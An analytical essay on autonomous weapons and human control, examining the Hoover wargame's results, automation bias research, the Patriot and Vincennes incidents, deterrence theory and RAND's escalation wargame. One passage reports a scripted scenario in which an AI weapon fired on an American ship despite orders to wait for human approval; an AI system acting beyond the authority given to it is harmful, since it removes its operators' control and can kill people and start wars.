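The game is even less able to detect the effects of combined treatments. Players might reasonably want both an accurate system and a well-trained crew before they let the weapon fire by itself, in which case either one alone would change little. But each combination of accuracy and training has only about 12 teams, so a difference between two combinations would have to be about 57 points for the game to detect it.

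These figures are only a rough guide. They apply to a single yes-or-no choice, and a score that combined several choices might be more sensitive. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, however, human players are idiosyncratic and have backgrounds that no experiment can adequately control. The language models in the same study did respond to the system's accuracy, but each model played 80 games, enough to detect a difference of about 31 points. The number of games may explain some of the contrast between people and models.

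### Did aggressive teams stay aggressive?

Lamparth and colleagues also looked at whether teams behaved consistently across the two moves. They labelled each option as either aggressive or de-escalatory, then calculated how likely teams were to act aggressively in the second move, given what they had chosen in the first. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Sample | After an aggressive first choice | After a restrained first choice |
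|---|---|---|
| 21 teams | 0.91 (0.76 to 1.00) | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.86) |
| 48 teams | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.00) | 0.65 (0.50 to 0.78) |

On the face of it, teams that started aggressively nearly always stayed aggressive, while about a third of those that started with restraint stayed restrained. The ranges for the 48 teams do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the result depends on what counts as aggressive, and the labels are odd.

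In the first move, all three ways of controlling the weapon count as aggressive, so a team that has people choose the target and decide whether to fire gets the same label as one that leaves both to the AI. Permission to fire at nearby Chinese vessels also counts as aggressive. Only the three orders to hold fire count as de-escalatory.

In the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. Every other option counts as aggressive, including "preserve status quo/deter", defensive military action and intelligence gathering. A team that wanted to find out what Beijing intended before doing anything else would therefore count as aggressive. If one aggressive choice is enough for a team to get that label, a team that picked two of the 11 kinds of response at random would get it in 54 cases out of 55.

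Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective and say they use them only to compare people with language models. That is a reasonable precaution, but their score still misses the difference in trust that the game is about, whether the players are people or models. The score subtracts a team's de-escalatory choices from its aggressive ones and divides by the total. If one team chooses full human control and another chooses automatic fire, and both order their ships to hold fire unless fired upon, both teams score zero.

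The probabilities also look doubtful. A team can tick several boxes, so it can start with both an aggressive order and a restrained one, for example by combining manual firing control with "hold fire unless fired upon". The paper on 21 teams gives the first probability more exactly as 0.905, which must be 19 out of 21 because no smaller number of teams gives a fraction that rounds to 0.905. All 21 teams must therefore have chosen something aggressive in the first move, and only two avoided doing so in the second.

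If there were only two exceptions, the probability of 0.67 for restrained teams would mean there were at most six such teams. Six teams would give a margin of error of nearly 40 points either way. The paper's margin is 19 points, about what 21 teams would give.

Both probabilities are most likely shares of all the teams. In the larger sample, they match 45 and 31 of the 48 teams. If this reading is right, 31 teams ordered their ships to hold fire in the first move and did something aggressive in the second. The share for these 31 teams would be lower than 0.94 mainly because fewer teams gave a hold-fire order, and it would not show whether cautious teams stayed cautious. This inference rests on rounded numbers and could be checked against the analysis code.

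If the inference is right, between 31 and 34 of the 48 teams gave at least one order to hold fire. The remaining third or so would have given none, even though avoiding escalation was one of the president's three priorities.

### Why might accuracy not have mattered?

The simplest explanation is that players do not want a machine to fire by itself in a crisis, however well it did in tests. Schneider's summary and Keating's session both support this. This is narrower than distrust of AI in general, since the players were happy to let the system find targets.

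But some of the caution may have nothing to do with AI. Schneider says that American players in her games, whether undergraduates or senior officials, nearly always hedge in the first move. They gather intelligence, perhaps try a covert or cyber operation, and play for time. She calls this "the throat-clearing move" and notes that some of her foreign audiences start more aggressively. A team with this habit might keep a person in charge of the weapon to put off a hard decision. Giving other teams an older automatic defence without AI would help show whether the caution came from AI or from this habit, because a habit of hedging should affect both weapons equally.

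Ignoring the accuracy figures could also be sensible. Even the better system would probably misjudge a few of the hundreds of encounters in the crisis, and one wrong shot could start a war. A team that cannot accept a single fatal mistake would reject automatic fire with either system. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the chance of any misjudgement in 300 independent encounters would be only about 3 percent. A treatment with that accuracy would be a better test of whether evidence can persuade players.

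Training is harder to interpret because it can make teams either more or less willing to let the system fire. One team may see a well-trained crew as a reason to trust the whole system, while another may conclude that sailors this good should make the decision themselves. If both reactions are common, they would cancel out in the average, and the researchers would see no effect even though many teams had considered the training.

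Players learn about accuracy and training before they choose a setting for the weapon, and about China's reaction only later, when they are answering a different question. Xi's secret speech is also much harder to overlook than a range of percentages in a briefing. The three results together therefore do not show that players respond to the rival's intentions and ignore the machine's specifications, though that would fit the way officials work, since they spend their careers judging foreign governments and rarely have to judge software.

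The game had so few teams that it could have missed a real effect of accuracy, although this does not show that one exists. It would probably have detected an effect of more than 40 points, so one that large is unlikely, but a smaller effect remains possible. To test whether players care more about China than about the weapon, researchers would need to redesign the game so that China's intentions vary in the first move, while teams are still deciding how much freedom to give the weapon.

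## Would keeping a person in the loop prevent an accidental attack?

In the 2025 session of the Hoover game, the players told the AI system to wait for a human order, and it fired on an American ship anyway. Keating, who played in it, describes this only as a malfunction. A fault or a wrong setting could also let a real weapon fire without approval. Even when the equipment works, a person may approve an attack on a target that the system has misidentified, or may have too little time to check. Better training might help a sailor notice a wrong identification, but it would not stop a launcher from firing without approval.

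### Firing without approval

Something close to the scripted malfunction happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them, either automatically or on a person's command. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, describes it as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In March, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Army responded by putting its launchers on standby, so a person would have to take a deliberate step before any launch.

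Less than two weeks later, an officer ordered launchers back to "ready" status, meaning only to prepare them. The system then fired by itself and killed the pilot of an American navy fighter. ARI, an American advocacy group, recounts the case in a 2026 paper that draws on the work of John Hawley, an army engineering psychologist. According to Hawley, the officer did not know or had forgotten that ready status would make the system fire automatically.

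In this case the Army had added a human step as a safeguard, and the officer who was supposed to carry it out removed it without realising. The Hoover players are further from the weapon than that officer was. They tick a box in a capital city, and crews on several ships then have to turn the order into settings on a network that nobody has used in a crisis. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, told Keating that human control means, at a minimum, that a system does not exceed the authority people have given it. Engineers and crews can test for this before a crisis, including what happens each time someone changes the mode. Asking another official to approve the shot would not help if the weapon can fire without that approval.

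### How many alarms would be false?

Even a weapon that always waits for approval can give the person a bad choice of targets. Suppose that 200 vessels are near a carrier group and 4 of them are about to attack. The AI system judges 95 percent of the attackers correctly, and 95 percent of the harmless vessels too. On average it raises

- 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 true alarms, and
- 196 × 0.05 = 9.8 false alarms.

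So 9.8 of the 13.6 alarms, or 72 percent, are wrong. A sailor who approved every one of them would fire on about ten harmless boats to stop four attackers. This happens because there are so many more harmless vessels than attackers, and a better system reduces the problem without removing it:

| Accuracy for both kinds of vessel | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
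| 70% | 2.8 | 58.8 | 95% |
| 85% | 3.4 | 29.4 | 90% |
| 95% | 3.8 | 9.8 | 72% |
| 99% | 3.96 | 1.96 | 33% |

The accuracy levels are the ends of the two ranges that Lamparth and colleagues gave their teams. Everything else is an assumption, including the equal rates for missed attacks and false alarms, which the game does not separate. The split between these errors matters a great deal, because a program that labelled every vessel harmless would be right about 196 of the 200, an accuracy of 98 percent, but would miss every attack.

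The number of attackers is also invented. If 40 of the 200 vessels were attacking, the 95 percent system would raise 38 true alarms and 8 false ones, so only 17 percent of its alarms would be wrong. Its alarms are therefore much less reliable in a crisis than in a battle, because nearly every vessel nearby is harmless before the shooting starts. Killing the wrong people at that stage could also start a war.

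Over the hundreds of incidents in the game's script, even a low error rate adds up. If the system raises a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless encounters, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95, or 95 percent.

This assumes that the encounters are independent, but real ones would not be. The same sea glare or type of fishing boat could fool the system repeatedly. For a given average error rate, mistakes that occur together make it more likely that the system will make no errors at all, but when it does fail, it may select several harmless boats as targets at once. Shots at several boats would look more like a deliberate attack to Beijing than a single shot would.

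A person who checks the alarms can prevent most of these mistakes. Suppose a sailor using the 95 percent system correctly rejects nine out of ten false alarms. The expected number of harmless vessels fired on falls from 9.8 to about one. If the errors are independent, the sailor still has a 63 percent chance of wrongly approving an attack on at least one of the 196 harmless vessels. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the sailor would have to catch about 99.5 percent of the false alarms without rejecting the few real ones. Experiments are needed to show whether people can come close to that rate.

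### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

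People who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some knowledge and experience of AI and 16 percent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people trust it more than they would with none. But the advice was randomly right or wrong in each round, so a changed answer could be a correction or a new mistake. These rates measure willingness to follow advice, which is only part of automation bias.

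The same experiment suggests a possible reason why the system's accuracy had no detectable effect on the teams in the Hoover game. Horowitz and Kahn described the AI to some participants as extensively tested and to others as still in testing. Participants given the better description changed their answers only about 1.7 percentage points more often. Following advice about an aircraft differs from authorising a weapon, but if the effect on the Hoover teams was similarly small, it could not have been detected with only 48 teams.

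Future officers accepted wrong AI advice less often than the public did. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted mistakes in the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent. Those shares include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often people accept an error. In trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as knowledge of AI, the estimates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets' rate, about one error in twelve, is close to the sailor's in the example above.

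The cadets also responded to evidence about the adviser, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when it was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. Their training may explain this, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between the cadets and the public. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing.

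Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is probably misleading as evidence that people distrust good machines more than they trust bad ones, because it seems to count cadets who were right from the start and changed nothing as having rejected the advice. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions offered AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included such advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer.

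Other research also suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not, all four of which used experts working on tasks from their own field. Many of the others hired online workers to judge things they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and these workers had little reason to check the machine's answer.

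A ship's crew has good reason to check a target's identity before firing, but so did the soldiers who operated Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was waiting for approval, and a person confirmed a wrong identification. Army guidance had made automatic fire the default, and critics said the training drilled routines at the expense of judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. Two of its 11 launches in 2003 brought down allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense, which quotes Hawley's conclusion that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

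This gives some support to the Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), which calls a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions a design failure. It argues that attention and skills fade when people have almost nothing to do. The crews in the Hoover scenario would have the opposite problem of too many alarms. After a day of false alarms, a tired sailor might start to reject them all, including a real one.

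### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, by mistake and killed 290 people, even though the ship's sensors were working properly. The Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The boats had earlier shot at its helicopter, much as the militia does in the Hoover scenario. During the fight, the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used.

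The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) uses the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what followed. An operator picked up a military identification signal, possibly from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label. A sailor then began to report that the plane was descending towards the ship, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer in charge of air defence passed the report to the captain without looking at his own display, and later said he had no reason to doubt his team.

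The investigators called in a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. People under stress who are sure they know what is happening may reject information that does not fit. About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, and the captain had less than a minute to make the final choice. The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report mattered. The general in charge of the region thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because the plane was heading straight for the ship and did not answer warnings.

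Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. If so, a crew that trusted the system more would have saved the passengers. Crowe wrote instead that the sensors had collected accurate data but that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to judge. His version is more convincing because he was writing about the system at the time, with the tapes available. Aegis measured the plane's altitude correctly, and people decided what the plane was. Design also played a part, because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed.

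The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis used similar technology, but Patriot crews learned to rely on the system, while the Navy trained Aegis crews to put human judgement first. Crews of both systems killed people they should have protected or left alone. There are too few cases to tell which approach is safer.

### Would people do better alone?

People also misidentify targets without AI. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists, after intelligence officers had marked the building as a Yugoslav military office. People had chosen and approved that target over days. The Minab school strike also followed from an incorrect record of what the site was. It happened during a campaign that used AI to help choose targets, but AI's role in that strike is still unclear. A fair test of the Hoover weapon would therefore compare it with an exhausted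 crew making the same decisions without AI, which the game does not do.

Help from machines may also give people more time. Crowe pointed out that the long range of the Aegis radar normally lets a crew gather information and think, an advantage that largely disappears close to an enemy airfield. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so ships there would often have the same difficulty with aircraft. But a boat approaching at 30 knots takes more than two minutes to cover two kilometres. If software noticed it early, a sailor could use those minutes to look through a camera, call the boat by radio or fire a warning shot.

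That time is valuable only if the crew is free to use it. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. It cites research, including a study of drivers in automated cars, which suggests that people need at least about three seconds to grasp a situation and gain little after about seven. The Patriot operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds. Judging what a fishing crew intends is harder than recognising a car ahead, so five seconds would be very little in the Hoover crisis. ARI would also exempt defences that must act without delay, and the Navy could argue that this covers a ship defence system.

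Waiting to fire can also be dangerous. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, though the ship had not fired at it. The Navy then told its captains in the Gulf that they did not need to wait to be fired on, and the Vincennes sailed under those orders. Requiring human approval is better at preventing accidental attacks on slow boats than on aircraft, and is of little use when a missile is seconds away. This supports a compromise that the Hoover form leaves out, in which the system fires automatically at fast threats but needs human approval to fire at boats. But aircraft with people aboard should need approval too.

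### What American rules require

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials normally have to review such a weapon before the armed forces develop it and again before they field it. Operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack are exempt. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, a republished Politico article, reports critics' complaint that the directive's demand for "appropriate" human judgement is vague and that the directive contains a waiver.

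The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was partly about whether a supplier could set a stricter rule. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the company reportedly insisted that nobody use its software for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and wanted a person to make life-and-death decisions. Pentagon officials reportedly wanted to use the software as they saw fit. Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March. Even a victory would have covered only Anthropic's own models, which the Pentagon was already preparing to replace. It would not have changed the rules for another company's ship defence system.

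### What Washington and Beijing have promised

In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's written account. The statement was a political one rather than a treaty, with no means of checking whether either side kept to it. It also covers only nuclear weapons, so a conventional ship-defence system that fires automatically would not breach it.

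The 2026 talks covered AI more broadly but have produced less in writing about weapons. Xi and Donald Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, at their third meeting of the year. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

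Even in writing, Bessent's version would be ambiguous, because "involved" could mean that a sailor approves every shot or only that an admiral switched the system on that morning. Neither government could easily check the settings on the other's ships. Human involvement also does not always prevent mistaken attacks, since the Patriot crews of 2003 were involved in the decisions that killed allied airmen.

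A channel for talking about accidents may be more useful than a promise to prevent them. Two months before the Shenzhen talks, after a separate summit in Washington, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In the Hoover scenario, Washington could use the channel within minutes to say that the shots were a mistake and that the system was now off. But Beijing might not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

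Washington would also have to get its facts right. Hours after the Vincennes fired, Crowe told the public that the plane had been diving and had left the commercial air corridor. The navy's investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe was relaying the ship's report. An American official who used the new channel on the first day of a crisis would rely on the same kind of report, and if it proved false, Beijing would have a reason to disbelieve the apology as well.

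## Does delegating fire to machines strengthen deterrence or speed up escalation?

A navy that lets machines fire by themselves mainly gains speed, but it risks killing people by mistake. It might also deter opponents better, because they may find a threat more credible if carrying it out doesn't depend on a leader's resolve. Critics answer that the same loss of control could turn a clash at sea into a war that neither government chose. Strategists have argued both cases mostly in theory, but RAND, an American research organisation, published a wargame in 2020 in which the players had such weapons and used them.

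### A threat that needs no nerve

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, used the game of chicken to explain threats of this kind. Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. Each threatens to keep going, but neither threat is convincing, because a driver who sees that the other won't swerve would rather swerve than die. One way to win is to throw the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver, who then has to swerve because the first driver no longer can.

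Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, imagined in 2019 how AI could do the same for a president. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* retells his example, an altered version of the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 President Kennedy ordered the navy to stop ships carrying weapons to Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. In Horowitz's version, Kennedy programs a system to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to run the blockade, and convinces Moscow that it will do so without waiting for his order. Soviet leaders who doubt that he would risk nuclear war over a cargo ship can no longer count on him to back down.

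The argument depends on four premises:

1. The opponent doubts that the leader would carry out the threat in person.
2. Once the machine is on, the leader can't call it off, or couldn't do so in time.
3. The opponent knows this and believes it before deciding what to do.
4. The machine fires if the opponent crosses the line, and otherwise holds its fire.

Few opponents doubt that a destroyer would shoot at a missile flying towards it, so automating that decision adds little to deterrence. Automatic fire adds most where a leader would hesitate, for example over a cargo ship or fishing boat that comes too close, but those are also the targets a government would most regret hitting by mistake.

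The second premise creates a risk for the side making the threat. If a sailor can switch the system off, the opponent can still hope that the sailor will, but removing that option also means nobody can stop a mistake. In the real blockade, on 25 October, Kennedy let the Soviet tanker Bucharest through because it carried only oil. A system with orders to fire on any Soviet ship would have attacked it. Two days later American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. Its captain, who could not reach Moscow, nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. Horowitz himself wrote that armed forces in a crisis value few things more than understanding the situation and keeping control of decisions.

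A steering wheel flying out of a window is also much easier to see than a software setting. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, works through a blockade much like Horowitz's. Unmanned weapons guard a line and attack any foreign craft that comes within a set distance, and an opponent approaches in crewed ships. What follows depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the defender has got this across:

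| | Opponent has understood the warning | Opponent has not |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons behave predictably | Tripwire deterrence | Single-side uncertainty |
| Weapons do not | Tripwire bluff | Brinkmanship deterrence |

Sacks, an officer in the US Marine Corps Reserve, considers tripwire deterrence the most stable of these, since both sides know where the line is and what will happen if it is crossed. But an opponent may be unable to tell a tripwire from a bluff. Even the defender may not know whether the threat is real, because combat often differs from test conditions. Washington and Beijing also keep the design of such weapons secret. Sacks suggests demonstrating a new weapon at a large exercise, which would prove what it can do but not which setting it is on during a crisis.

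The fourth premise can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that the weapon fires on a ship that crosses the line, and *q* the chance that it fires on one that stays away. If crossing unharmed is worth *G* to the opponent and coming under fire costs *L*, the opponent does better to stay away when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

Delegation strengthens the threat by raising *p*. Errors weaken it by raising *q*, and a weapon that was equally likely to fire in both cases would give the opponent no reason to hold back. In practice *q* should be small, so the threat would survive. The cost of errors falls mainly on the defender, because many harmless ships may pass for each one that means to cross. These invented figures show the trade:

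| | A leader decides | A machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a ship tries to cross | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that it comes under fire if it does | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of a crossing without a shot | 14% | 0.25% |
| Chance of shots at a ship that crosses | 6% | 4.75% |
| Chance of shots at any of 100 harmless ships | 0% | 9.5% |

The last row assumes that the machine wrongly fires on one harmless ship in a thousand and that the leader never does, which favors the leader. The machine almost guarantees that nobody runs the blockade. It also raises the overall chance of shooting from 6 percent to about 14 percent, and any shooting could start a war. To keep that chance at 6 percent, the machine would have to wrongly fire on no more than about one harmless ship in 7,500.

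### Faster than anyone can stop it

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, compares the danger of automated fighting to a stock market crash. In May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell nearly 9 percent within minutes and recovered in less than an hour. Investigators blamed much of the crash on trading programs reacting to one another. In a "flash war", two countries' automated weapons would fire in reply to each other before a commander could step in.

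The market had safeguards that a war between two navies would lack, since no outside authority could pause the fighting and no one could reverse a sinking. An automatic five-second pause in trading of a key futures contract helped to stop the market's fall, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

But most weapons are much slower than trading programs. A missile that flies just below the speed of sound needs about 11 minutes to cover 200 kilometres. Two ships' defence systems also don't trigger each other just by being switched on, because each fires at incoming threats, and one ship's interceptor normally doesn't threaten the other ship. A chain reaction would need weapons allowed to attack the source of a shot, or sensors that mistake a defensive launch for an attack. Cyber defence is closer to automated trading in speed. Junichi Fukuda, writing for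 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, argues that cyber defence programs have to respond by themselves, because waiting for a person would mean losing.

Even at a slower pace, a machine may miss signs that the other side wants to stop. When the American commander in the Hoover scenario does not return the militia's fire, Chinese officers could take this as a wish to avoid a fight. A system programmed to return fire would have sent the opposite message. James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen said in an interview for *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that an AI built around fixed goals may overlook a chance to de-escalate even when it works properly, because nobody designed it to build trust. In an earlier article, Johnson went further and argued that even AI that only advises leaders will be "fundamentally destabilizing", since it replaces human empathy and intuition.

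A crisis could also skip stages of escalation. In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, with limited nuclear use starting at about rung 15 and uncontrolled nuclear war at the top. Leaders can stop at each rung and see what the other side does. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, thinks modern technology, including AI, could carry a crisis past several rungs at once. She calls this "wormhole escalation".

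Hersman's argument applies even if humans keep control. An enemy could feed false data into the software that assesses threats, or a convincing fake video could push leaders into a hasty decision. During the short war between India and Pakistan in 2025, misinformation flooded social media on both sides and encouraged each to take a more aggressive stance.

Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies gives an example in which nobody is deceived. The United States tries to destroy a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. A battle management program reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The substitution makes sense as a way to hit the target, but it leaves Chinese officers seconds rather than minutes to judge whether the attack is nuclear. A human in the loop might well approve it because the target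 has not changed.

### Winning too quickly

James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a danger that comes from AI working well. He says the United States might use AI so much better than China that it rapidly won a war over Taiwan, which would put pressure on Beijing to use nuclear weapons right away.

In the CSIS and MIT games, failing invasions led China teams to use nuclear weapons, but only after weeks of fighting, and some players of the earlier invasion game thought a quick failure would be safer. No game has compared a fast American victory with a slow one while nuclear weapons were available, so both sides of the debate are guessing about the effect of speed.

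A better reason for concern is that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten satellites and other parts of command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, as Acton (2018) warned in *Escalation Through Entanglement*. An American commander might attack such a system to win the conventional war, and Beijing might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. AI-enabled targeting could make this worse by finding more of these systems in the first hours, when Chinese leaders would know least about American intentions.

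Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, answers that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so even a rapid one would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence. He accepts that shared command systems complicate this. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether China would still trust its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability). If it did, a quick defeat over Taiwan would not force it to use its missiles before it lost them. Its leaders might still fear losing power, but they would have time to think.

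Fear of a fast defeat could make an accidental nuclear war more likely even before any fighting begins. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory. A government that expects to lose within hours might increase the risk of accidental war by allowing local commanders to launch nuclear weapons, or by planning to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack.

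### RAND's wargame

RAND's game is set in a future in which China dominates East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it. All of them have AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Huh Wong and eight co-authors describe the game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Taiwan is not the object of the crisis, which centres on Japan and on the Senkakus, a group of islands that Japan controls and China claims. Fukuda's account gives the moves in order:

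1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The carrier is so little modernised that it hardly matters.
2. American and Japanese forces hold a large exercise around the Senkakus, with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings. China only watches.
3. Following its AI's instructions, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans can't see the point of this, and the blockade fails.
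4. China begins unrestricted submarine warfare to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sinks a cargo ship that has no crew.
5. The United States and Japan send forces to hunt the submarines, and China shoots down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sink a Chinese submarine with people on board. These are the first deaths.
6. China launches a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdraw out of range, and China declares victory.

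The game stopped there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. Fukuda's sequence of events supports Wong's point better than the one about speed. The Americans were baffled by what China's AI was doing with its destroyer, and misunderstandings like this can happen at any speed. The United States and Japan chose to sink the submarine, which caused the first deaths, after concluding that China had gone too far. The sequence fits inadvertent escalation, but it doesn't look much like a flash war.

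The jump from losing one submarine to attacking whole fleets is closer to the skipped steps Hersman describes, although Fukuda presents it as retaliation for the crew's deaths, not as a computer error. China won, so Acton's argument was not tested.

### What the players signalled

RAND's players also changed how freely their weapons could act in order to signal resolve, as Horowitz imagined for the blockade of Cuba. The clearest case, the exercise around the Senkakus, is hard to interpret. China did not attack the ships, but it might have left them alone anyway, and it then put pressure on Japan elsewhere, at a port. If automatic fire deterred China at all, it seems to have protected little beyond the ships themselves.

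The players in Keating's session of the Hoover game, by contrast, kept a human in the loop throughout, perhaps because their task was different. The RAND ships defended against missiles, and a team can announce automatic fire against missiles without threatening anyone who isn't attacking. The Hoover weapon also had to deal with crowded waters and ambiguous behaviour.

RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones, because killing people is a much bigger step than destroying equipment. China's players could treat the empty cargo ship and the drones as low-stakes targets. Those losses provoked the allies into killing a submarine crew, though the researchers had wondered before the game whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. Wong recalled that the game changed completely after the first deaths.

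Sacks describes an older tripwire, the army brigade that the United States sent to West Berlin in 1961 to convince Moscow that an attack on the city would bring America into the war. Losing a drone does not signal the same commitment. This is a difficulty for the American plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones, which could help to sink an invasion fleet but would be weaker evidence that Washington was willing to lose people for Taiwan. However, RAND also found that replacing crewed forces with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

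RAND tried to explain the escalation by looking at whether people or machines made the decisions and which of them were exposed to attack. It considered a force safest when people decide and machines are exposed, because people can slow events down and losing a machine gives less reason to retaliate. The United States and Japan came closest to this arrangement, while China came closest to the opposite, with machines making many of the decisions and people aboard the submarine. The safer arrangement put the allies at a disadvantage, because they mostly reacted while China chose when to escalate. A commander who read only that result might conclude that delegating more decisions to machines is the way to win.

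One game is weak evidence for such a conclusion, and RAND calls the report exploratory. China and the allies differed in many ways besides their use of AI, and the players never faced the same crisis without autonomous weapons for comparison. People usually decide what the imaginary machines do in this kind of game, so the odd blockade of one port may reflect what people expect from AI more than how it would behave. The game is better evidence that players find unmanned targets tempting, since that was a human reaction.

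### Would leaders give up control?

The arguments for deterrence and for a flash war both assume that leaders will hand over the decision to fire to machines. In a 2026 article, Horowitz doubts this for nuclear weapons, because leaders generally avoid limiting their own choices about escalation and armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control. He also says there is too little evidence to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability, a limit that applies to both Johnson's prediction and the optimists'.

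Horowitz expects the danger to change as people get used to the technology. At first they may trust it more than it deserves and miss its errors. Disappointment can then lead them to trust it too little, even as it improves, and ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. Horowitz offers these periods as a model, not a measurement, and not every technology goes through them. The Hoover players, who wanted human oversight even at some loss of effectiveness, look more like people who trust the technology too little than people who trust it too much.

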